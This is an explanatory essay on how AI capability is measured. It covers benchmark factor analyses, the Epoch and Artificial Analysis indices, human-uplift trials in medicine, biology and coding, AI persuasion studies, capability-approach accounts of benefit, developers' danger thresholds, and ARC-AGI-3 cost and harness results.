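Researchers have applied the same methods to AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls the analogy "mathematical (rather than cognitive)", and the method does not require models to think like people.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and Krakauer all found one dominant factor. So did a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes.

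| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the main factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | Reading, writing and specialist knowledge |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | None clear enough to count |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | None |
| Epoch AI | At least 8 scores each | Created since 2023 | About half | Borderline |

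Krakauer's 90% comes from only 19 models, those with scores on all five benchmarks. Epoch AI's "about half" is more impressive than it looks, because it covers many more benchmarks, but Epoch AI filled in missing scores by averaging those of similar models, which may have made the data look tidier than they are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* also describes an earlier study of 29 models that found three related factors instead of one: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

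Epoch AI's second factor separated models that were good at working as agents from models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the agent end were all versions of Claude, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI. The factor was only borderline significant, but Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found a similar pattern by another method. Most generations of Claude did better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than expected from their overall scores, though the gap in mathematics had nearly closed for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A ranking that weighted mathematics heavily would therefore have placed many Claude models lower.

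Comparing models released years apart exaggerates the general factor. A model from 2025 is better than one from 2019 at nearly everything, so two benchmarks will correlate if both include models from many years, whatever they measure. When Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks ranked the same models, it found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields. Epoch AI warns in a newsletter that a wide range of release dates inflates such correlations.

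Krakauer tried to correct for progress over time by subtracting the score expected from each model's release date. The general factor then explained 77% of the variation instead of 90%, so that progress accounts for only some of the agreement between benchmarks. Models that scored higher than expected for their release date on one benchmark tended to do so on the others too.

The title of Krakauer's paper also refers to a fall in the general factor, but the evidence for this is much weaker. On four benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among models released from September 2024 onward. But the second figure is based on four models, and by then scores on several benchmarks were close to the maximum, which left little variation to explain.

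After he subtracted the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average across all ten of −0.24. He took this as evidence of specialized abilities hidden beneath the general one, but arithmetic nearly guarantees that average. Once the total is subtracted from five benchmarks that count about equally toward it, a model left above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others, so the average correlation will be about −0.25 even if only noise remains. The two pairs that stayed clearly positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic correlated with writing short programs.

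### Why the leaders are harder to rank

A high correlation among all models doesn't imply a high correlation among the best ones. Height and reading ability correlate strongly among children aged five to fifteen, because older children are taller and read better, but only very weakly among ten-year-olds.

Suppose a model's score on each of two tasks is the sum of a shared ability and a separate skill, and the shared ability has twice the standard deviation of each separate skill. Scores on the two tasks then correlate at 0.8. If the shared ability varies only a quarter as much among the leading models, but the separate skills vary as much as they do among all models, the correlation within the leading group is 0.2. Changing the tasks' weights from equal to 80/20 would then reverse the order of about one pair of leading models in seven, compared with one pair in sixteen among all models.

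A general factor can explain nearly all the difference between a 2023 model and a 2026 model but be little help in choosing between Fable 5.1 and Astra. Both claims about weights can therefore be true. The weights hardly matter to a historian who wants to know whether AI has improved, but they may decide which company can advertise the most intelligent model.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index avoids choosing weights

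Epoch AI uses the agreement between benchmarks to build a composite score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, without setting weights by hand. It uses the same S-shaped curve from item response theory that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used for capability, but applies it to scores on whole benchmarks. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and steepness (how quickly scores rise with capability). If each benchmark has a steepness of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score about 88% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140, 50% on one of 150 and 12% on one of 160.

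Models can be compared even if they don't all take the same tests. Suppose one model took tests 1 and 2, and another took tests 2 and 3. Their results on test 2 show how the two models compare, which helps place tests 1 and 3 on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, is named for this way of linking tests, which allows comparisons over many years even though models soon reach the top of any single benchmark. Epoch AI says that Google DeepMind funded the paper and that some DeepMind researchers helped write it, but that the index is an independent product.

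The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it scores only models with at least four benchmark results. It says that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of these steps depends on the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. The objection matters for judging whether progress is speeding up, but less so for rankings, since stretching part of a scale doesn't change the order of the models on it.

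Nobody decides that mathematics should count for 20% of the index, but Epoch AI still decides which benchmarks to collect. It looks for ones that are diverse, widely used, economically valuable and not yet too easy. It leaves out tests that rank models by head-to-head contests because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. It also acknowledges that highly specialized models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. The best program for reading X-rays could rank near the bottom, but that would be a poor reason for a hospital to reject it.

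Different composite scores seem to give similar answers to broad questions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which studies how academic papers represent AI capabilities, mainly used Epoch AI's index. Two of its main results kept the same direction when it used Artificial Analysis's index instead, which was possible for 55% of the papers. This is reassuring about trends, but it doesn't test whether the two indices rank the same systems highest.

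### What happened when Artificial Analysis changed its tests

Artificial Analysis chooses both the tests and the weights for its Intelligence Index. Some revisions change very little. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis updated one of the tests and the models that grade answers, and reported that the rankings stayed largely the same.

Two revisions in September had more effect. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis removed a science test on which the best models had reached the ceiling. It added AA-Briefcase, which imitates weeks of office work, and the test of professional documents. Fable 5.1 still ranked first. Three days later, the company introduced a harder version of Terminal-Bench and replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA, which covers tasks across many business applications. The August scores below come from noze's copy of OpenAI's table.

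| Model | Score on the August version | Score on the version of 7 September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 |

Astra rose from fourth to joint first. The three Claude models stayed in the same order, and all five models scored lower because the new tests were harder. The test settings may have differed slightly, and rounding may hide a small gap between the two leaders. Still, Astra most likely rose because the questions changed. Its advantage over Fable 5.1 on the new Terminal-Bench alone contributed 0.7 points.

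The company changed the index partly to replace tests that were too easy and to use more private questions, so that developers couldn't train models on the answers. By 7 September, tests with private questions or answers made up 45% of the index. People with very different purposes can agree that a test is worse if some models have seen the answers. But the company also says that it weights the index toward real-world use, and it gave AA-Briefcase 15% of the total, tied with one other test for the largest share. Somebody who mainly wanted a model to discuss poetry would have no reason to accept that choice.

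Revising a test can change the ranking even if the subjects and their weights stay the same. Suppose the counselling test for systems A and B has 100 questions, of which A answers 50 correctly and B answers 70. Forty of these are easy questions that both get right. If the examiner removes them, A has 10 out of 60 and B has 30 out of 60. With the subjects still weighted equally, A's average falls from 0.70 to about 0.53 and B's falls from 0.65 to 0.55, so B now leads. Removing the easy questions widened the gap between the systems in counselling, which gave that subject more influence on the ranking.

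Artificial Analysis did something similar in October. Version 5 of its index includes a physics test with 70 questions, and Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. Removing them makes it easier to tell the best models apart, which is a good reason to do it, but it also makes differences in physics count for more in the total.

On version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Opus 5.5 led three of the nine tests, Astra led two, and four other models led one each. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best result on Terminal-Bench 4.0, even though its total was 12 points below Opus 5.5's. The company now gives knowledge work, coding, science and general questions 25% of the weight each. The 7 September version gave agent tasks and general questions 30% each, and coding and science 20% each. Equal weights are easy to understand, but no experiment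 could show that coding should count for 25% rather than 20%.

In the published results, Opus 5.5 beat Astra by 46% to 42% on a coding test that carries 15% of the weight and lost by 61% to 72% on the physics test, which carries 10%. Moving one percentage point of weight from the coding test to the physics test therefore cuts Opus 5.5's lead by 0.15 points, and moving about seven would make the two models equal. (This assumes a lead of exactly one point, and Astra got its 72% at a slightly lower effort setting.) Someone who cared more about physics than about merging code could easily prefer those weights. Bringing Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Opus 5.5 would require a far more drastic change to the index.

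### What a common factor can leave out

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Similarly, a large department store may sell better bread and better shoes than a small one, but good baking doesn't produce good shoes, and the shoes would get worse if the store stopped spending money on them.

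Existing scores can't easily show whether models have one general ability or many separate skills. Larger models tend to do better, and in the study of 29 models, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with a measure of model size. But size might help because it strengthens a general ability or because it leaves room for more separate skills. In Ilić and Gignac's much larger sample, size explained only 25% of the variation in the general factor. Krakauer adds that developers train models on overlapping collections of text and work to improve scores on well-known benchmarks. Both practices would produce correlations between scores even without a single underlying ability.

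Epoch AI treats Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It suggests that a better test would be to find an unusual task that developers haven't trained for and see whether the general factor predicts performance on it. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

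On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, Astra 29.8% and Fable 5.1 27.6%, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 has improved even on robot tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. The three models ranked in the same order on the software test from November, with scores of 69.9%, 65.5% and 56.3%. Someone who believes in a general ability would expect this agreement. But Fable 5.2's narrow lead over Astra in software gave no reason to predict that it would score more than twice as high with the robot. The results also cover only three models, and a developer with a commercial interest supplied at least some of the figures.

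More fundamentally, a common factor can only reflect the tests that people include. A set of ten tests might have eight of coding and two of counselling, with a correlation of 0.8 between tests of the same skill and none between the two skills. The first principal component would then explain 66% of the variation, about the same share as in Ilić and Gignac's study, and give counselling no weight. With eight counselling tests and two coding tests, it would still explain 66% but give coding no weight. Real data are less extreme, because every major benchmark has contributed to the main factor, but they don't cover abilities for which there is no benchmark.

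Some test makers deliberately leave fields out. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in the fields where they expect the most advanced models to be most valuable. They included chip design, law and quantitative trading and left out government and real estate. They criticize other benchmarks for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Like OpenAI in its charter, they decided what was worth counting before they compared any systems, but they gave their reason. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall despite doing badly at software engineering, so a software company should not choose a model by its overall rank alone.

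A helpline would learn even less from these rankings, because none of the nine tests in version 5 of Artificial Analysis's index covers counselling. The best coding model would score the same 58 however well or badly it comforted a frightened caller.

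## Whether an ability can be measured without saying who uses it and who is affected

If the helpline wrote its own counselling test, it could have each model talk to callers alone, or it could check whether volunteers using each model did better than volunteers working without one. The two tests might not rank the same model first, and neither would measure whether the callers were better off a month later.

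"For whom?" can mean "used by whom?" or "good for whom?", and the answers can differ, as when a fraudster uses a model to rob a pensioner. Experiments can show how much a system's results depend on who uses it. They can also show who ended up with more money or better health, but calling that a benefit requires a view of what is good for a person.

### Patients and doctors with a chatbot

Bean and colleagues at Oxford asked 1,298 members of the public to work through ten medical scenarios. According to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), those who used one of three language models were no better than a control group at choosing what kind of care to seek, and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions. Yet the models did well on the same scenarios by themselves. The researchers found that people and models exchanged incomplete information,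 and that people struggled to use the models' suggestions.

Small losses at each step can add up to this result. Suppose a model identifies the right condition 90% of the time when it has all the facts and 40% of the time when an important one is missing. If half the users leave out an important fact, the model is right in 65% of conversations. If users then accept a correct suggestion only 70% of the time, and never find the answer otherwise, about 46% of them end up with the right condition.

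Medical training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The same paper describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians showed no statistically significant improvement in diagnostic reasoning with a language model compared with their usual resources. The model again did well alone. A trial of that size could easily miss a modest improvement, but it doesn't support the idea that a doctor with a good model must do better than a doctor without one.

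Even a test of the model alone has a user in a sense, because an examiner writes out the case, includes the symptoms that matter and asks a clear question. The score therefore predicts what the model would do for a person who describes an illness as well as the examiner did. The model has a real ability under those conditions, but a frightened parent may not describe an illness that well.

### Novices with a biology problem

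In biology, two studies with models from about the same period had very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. The study gave novices difficult problems to solve at a computer. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between working with AI models and working with only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked under only one of these conditions.

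Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. But the models often did better alone than the novices using them. The novices were probably more skilled than most users, since some of them had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts.

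Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this kind of help carries over to a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attempted five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions without human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main outcome was finishing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the sequence.

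So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect in either direction. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from about a quarter to more than two and a half. Other results favoured the models slightly. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant, and a larger share of that group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in an analysis they had not planned in advance and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

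Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

On a computer task, a correct answer is the finished product, so an examiner can compare the model, the person and the two together. In the laboratory, the models needed a person to do the physical work, so there is no model-only score for the main outcome. Their high scores on biology benchmarks measured knowledge that might help with part of the work. All of these models are more than a year old, and current ones may give better advice, but nobody could tell from a higher benchmark score alone how much more often a novice would succeed.

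### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR's early-2025 trial of AI coding tools is now mainly of historical interest, but it still shows that users can misjudge how much a model helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

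METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial and 4% for the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals include no effect, and METR considers the figures very weak evidence because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours without AI but two with it.

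Holding back tasks like these can hide almost the whole effect. A programmer might have eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each without it and two hours each with it. AI would cut her total from 56 hours to 20. If she withholds the two long tasks, the trial will show that AI saves her no time.

Surveys avoid this difficulty but again rely on people's own estimates. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, people reported that AI tools had made them a median of three times as fast and had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR suspects that they had in mind its earlier finding that people overestimate how much time they are saving.

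Uplift depends partly on how good the user already is at the task. A programmer who has spent five years on a project may know at once where a bug is, while a newcomer might need a day to find it. A model that finds it in an hour saves the newcomer most of a day and wastes the expert's time, but METR would give the model the same time horizon whoever used it.

### Why two separate scores don't give the joint one

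*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a proof by Peng and colleagues that testing a person and an AI separately for overall accuracy isn't enough to calculate how they would do together. If the rule for combining their answers uses only their overall accuracy, the pair generally isn't guaranteed to do better than both the person and the AI.

Suppose a doctor and a program each read 80 of 100 X-rays correctly. If they misread the same 20, someone choosing between their answers can get no more than 80 right. If they never misread the same X-ray, that person could get anywhere from 60 to 100 right, depending on how often they choose the correct answer when the two disagree. The two scores of 80 don't determine which of these results will occur.

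*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes how Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory to separately estimate the AI's ability, each person's ability alone, and each person's ability when working with the AI. People who were better at working out what others know and want (theory of mind) did better with the AI but no better alone. The estimated benefit for someone with none of this skill was close to zero, though very uncertain.

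How well people did with the AI on questions it could answer correlated at 0.80 with how well they did with it on questions it couldn't. So they weren't simply copying the AI's answers, because then the people who gained most on the first kind of question wouldn't have had any particular advantage on the second.

Skill at using an AI system is a human ability that researchers can measure like any other. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the user, like the wording of the prompt, can be one of the background conditions under which a system reliably succeeds. A researcher who writes that a model raised novices' accuracy from 10% to 40% has to say who the novices were, but doesn't have to care whether they succeed. The critics are right that researchers have to specify a user, at least for systems that people operate step by step. Specifying a user matters much less for an agent that runs a simulated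 vending business for a year without help.

### More code and the same number of downloads

Even when AI makes its user much more productive, the gain may not reach anybody else. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and followed the work from the first line of code to the finished product. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line as someone types to agents that work unsupervised.

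| Stage of the work | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The last figure leaves out the unsupervised agents because they can't release software directly, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* The study was not a randomized trial, so people may have adopted the tools when they were about to do more work anyway. The researchers checked for this in several ways, including by applying the same method to coding tools without AI.

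Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review, test and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, this gives:

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of code that arrives, H is the human effort available to deal with it, and both start at 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by about 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

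Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are bad or people just haven't discovered them yet, and they have no data on software that companies write for their own use.

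When a programmer writes 17 times as much code, the company selling the AI tool benefits if she pays for it. She may benefit too, if her employer rewards activity or she enjoys the work. But her colleagues may have more than twice as many pull requests to review, and an app that nobody opens does nothing for the public. Downloads are an imperfect guide to benefit, because a program that a father writes to help his daughter learn to read may be worth writing even if she is its only user. Still, an investor who took the rise in commits as a measure of benefit would be badly wrong, even though the count is correct.

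### When the affected person is the one being persuaded

Unlike writing code, persuasion always affects someone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

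AI moved people's ratings 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a later experiment, the canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 payment to Save the Children, a charity their firm had raised money for for years. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

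Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on the people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

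Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's advantage to the amount of information it provides. The AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. As in the medical scenarios, the ability depended on the conditions in which it was measured.

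The researchers could measure all of this without deciding whether anyone ought to agree with the policies. The person who changed her mind is part of the measurement only as what was moved, like the weight in a test of how much a crane can lift. Anyone reporting a persuasiveness score therefore has to say who was affected, but not whether the change was good for them.

The ability helps the persuader, at least when the other side doesn't have it too. Whether it helps the person persuaded depends largely on whether what she hears is true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about equally, and that people could hardly tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how much listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up. Some models were more accurate on average than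 the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so the same ten-point shift could leave one person better informed and another misled.

If both sides in a referendum use the same AI system, the company that supplies it may gain more than either of them. Neither side has a better advocate, but the company can decide which positions the system will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could pass to suppliers in this way even if all campaigners had equal access. They also think cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with large ones.

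### A mathematical account of benefit

A donor in the experiment gave away money she could have kept, and may have been pleased to do so. Judging whether she benefited requires an account of benefit that allows for her own values. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) offers one based on the "capability approach" of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in which a capability is something a person, rather than a machine, is really able to do or be. The account covers people who never chose to use a system, such as an older woman whose children install a surveillance device in her home, or a job applicant rejected by a program she doesn't know exists.

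London and Heidari begin with this relationship:

b = f(x; s, c)

- x is the person's resources, including any AI system she can use.
- c is her own characteristics, such as her eyesight and whether she can read.
- s is the relevant features of her society, such as whether there is a library nearby.
- f is the way she chooses to use her resources.
- b is the resulting list of things she does and is, such as reading books of her choice.

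Her freedom, Q, is the set of all the lists she could bring about. A smaller set, Q*, contains only the lists that keep her above a minimum in every basic area of life, including health, bodily integrity and control over her surroundings. Another function, v, rates each list separately against each of her own considered goals. The ratings aren't added up, because some people deny that everything in a life can be valued on one scale.

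London and Heidari's first condition for a morally permissible interaction is that it must not empty Q*. If a person could live above the minimums before, she must still have some way to do so afterwards. They admit that this requirement is weak. The colleague who overpaid for a broken bicycle and the donor could both still live above every minimum. They add that an interaction can meet this condition and still be wrong, because people also have a claim to pursue any reasonable plan of life that leaves others' basic entitlements intact.

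On this account, someone's life clearly goes better when it goes at least as well by each of her goals and better by at least one. This applies the dominance rule to goals instead of tasks. If a scheduling assistant raises a woman's rating for her career from 6 to 8 but lowers her rating for family life from 7 to 5, neither arrangement dominates the other, so the account doesn't rank them. That is frustrating if we want a verdict on the assistant, but the woman herself may be unable to say which life is better.

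London and Heidari also distinguish considered values from passing preferences, and this matters for persuasion. After a ten-minute chat, a donor may want to give because helping children is important to her, or because the chat made refusing feel shameful. Hackenburg and colleagues measured what people gave, which would be the same in both cases.

The equation also separates the two meanings of "for whom?". The AI system is part of x, and a researcher can describe it fully without mentioning anybody's values. What a person gets from it also depends on c and s, which is why a chatbot that does well alone can fail a patient who doesn't know which symptoms to report. Whether the result benefits her depends on v, so two people could use the same system equally well and get the same result, but only one of them might benefit.

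London and Heidari give Carrico's question a precise form, but people must still decide whose v to consult in the equation. They largely leave open which people an assessment must include, though they would give priority to those whom society has served badly in the past. Somebody must also set the minimums, and London and Heidari don't want the process automated.

### Danger thresholds

AI developers already specify users and harms when they decide which models need stronger safeguards. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic ran trials in which novices worked on acquiring biological weapons, and that the extra help Claude Opus 4 gave them contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections to the model. Anthropic's policy at the time distinguished between helping people with basic technical training and helping state weapons programmes.

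The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made a similar distinction. A model reached the "High" level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reached the "Critical" level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process without human intervention.

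Critics could fairly call this a concession, because the companies most inclined to advertise intelligence as a single score ask who is using the model, and for what, when the use could kill many people. They have good reason to ask. A model that tells a professor of virology nothing new might still teach a student a great deal, so how much it helps depends on who is using it.

But the threshold refers to a novice because uplift is the difference between what a person can do with a model and what the same person can do without it. She isn't a beneficiary in the critics' sense, because the limit isn't meant to benefit a poisoner. The interests that count are those of her possible victims, which the company considers when it decides how much uplift is too much. A model that could complete the work without human intervention would cross OpenAI's highest threshold even if it had no user.

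Two regulators could therefore accept every number in Hong and colleagues' trial and still disagree about what to do. One might demand safeguards because, at the top of the range, a novice is 2.6 times as likely to succeed. The other might consider the central estimate of 1.4 tolerable because the same models help medical researchers. They would disagree about how to weigh the people affected, and no further measurement of the models would settle that. If the novices were trainees at a vaccine factory, both would hope that the true figure was at the top of the range.

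## Whether a score means anything without its cost

"At what cost?" can refer to the cost of running a system, the cost of building it, or the harm its use does to other people. A hospital might pay $2 for each scan an X-ray program analyzes. The developer might have spent $50 million building the program. And a patient whose fracture the program misses may walk on a broken ankle for a week.

A measure of ability should include the running cost, but only as one of the conditions, like the limits on time and text in METR's tests. "Finds 95% of fractures at $2 a scan" describes a system more fully than "finds 95% of fractures". Whether $2 is too much is a question of worth, which a rural clinic and a city hospital may answer differently.

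On most definitions of intelligence, the cost of building the program affects what it is worth, not how intelligent it is. Building it cost $1 a scan if it reads 50 million scans and $1,000 a scan if it reads 50,000, but it finds the same share of fractures either way. The difference matters to investors, and the sums in AI are large. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a figure that doesn't separate building models from running them.

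Costs to other people belong to worth too, although they depend partly on how many fractures the program misses.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, who developed the ARC-AGI puzzles, included one kind of cost in his definition of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it knows or has built in at the start), its experience, and how hard it is to generalize from these to the tasks. The paper treats skill as only the output of intelligence. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) restates the definition as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure the learner needed.

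Suppose two programs learn a new card game. One wins 70% of its matches after 20 practice games, and the other needs 2,000 games to play as well. They now have the same skill, but by Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent, provided they started with similar knowledge. If the first program's designers had built in the strategy of a very similar game, more of its quick progress would be due to them.

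Chollet counts practice because the amount a system needed helps predict how it will do on an unfamiliar task, whether or not anyone cares about the expense. With unlimited practice or built-in knowledge, engineers can produce high skill at almost any task in a system that can't cope with anything new. Similarly, a patient choosing a surgeon for a routine operation has little reason to ask how long the surgeon took to learn it, but a hospital that wants someone to learn a new operation has good reason to ask.

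The Legg–Hutter measure leaves out computing time. An agent that computes for a century before each move gets the same score as one that computes for a second and makes the same moves. Chollet's definition doesn't clearly fix this, because it counts experience and prior knowledge but not electricity. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) suggests that an efficient system, in the sense of that definition, can use less computing power, among other things. The paper accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but expresses doubt that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. That doubt seems right, because most people would call a slow learner intelligent if they ended up with a deep understanding of physics.

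### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the latest benchmark in Chollet's series, puts players into unfamiliar games without instructions, so they must discover both the rules and the goal. It measures experience by counting actions. ARC Prize, the organization that runs it, first tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level. A system that needs more than that median is less efficient than people, however little it costs to run.

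ARC Prize reports cost alongside the score rather than as part of it. For an early version of the test, it published the cost per task, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites about $3,000 for each task that OpenAI's o3 model attempted at a high setting. For GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize gave the cost of each whole run. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also connects the points for a model at different reasoning levels, so readers can see what extra reasoning achieves.

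ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results, from September 2026:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
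| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. ARC Prize treats the Standard score of 62.7% as the "apples-to-apples" figure because every company's model gets the same minimal harness.

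Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, which Sol had used, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations had tripled the model's scores. This is a fair objection to treating the Standard score as the most a model can do. A harness that is the same for every model can still suit some of them badly, but if each company uses its own, the score partly measures the harness. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. Someone who plans to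 use Astra with OpenAI's features should look at 99.9%, and someone comparing it with another company's model should look at 62.7%.

Higher spending can't explain the gap between the two scores, because every Provider Adapter run scored higher and cost less than every Standard run. Within the Standard harness, maximum effort also gave the best score at the lowest cost. A model that works out a game's rules sooner may spend less money on useless moves.

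Astra did better than people on Chollet's measure of efficiency, which counts experience. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But the count of actions leaves out the model's training. ARC Prize designs the games to require only basic knowledge so that this omission matters less, and it doesn't claim that Astra has reached AGI.

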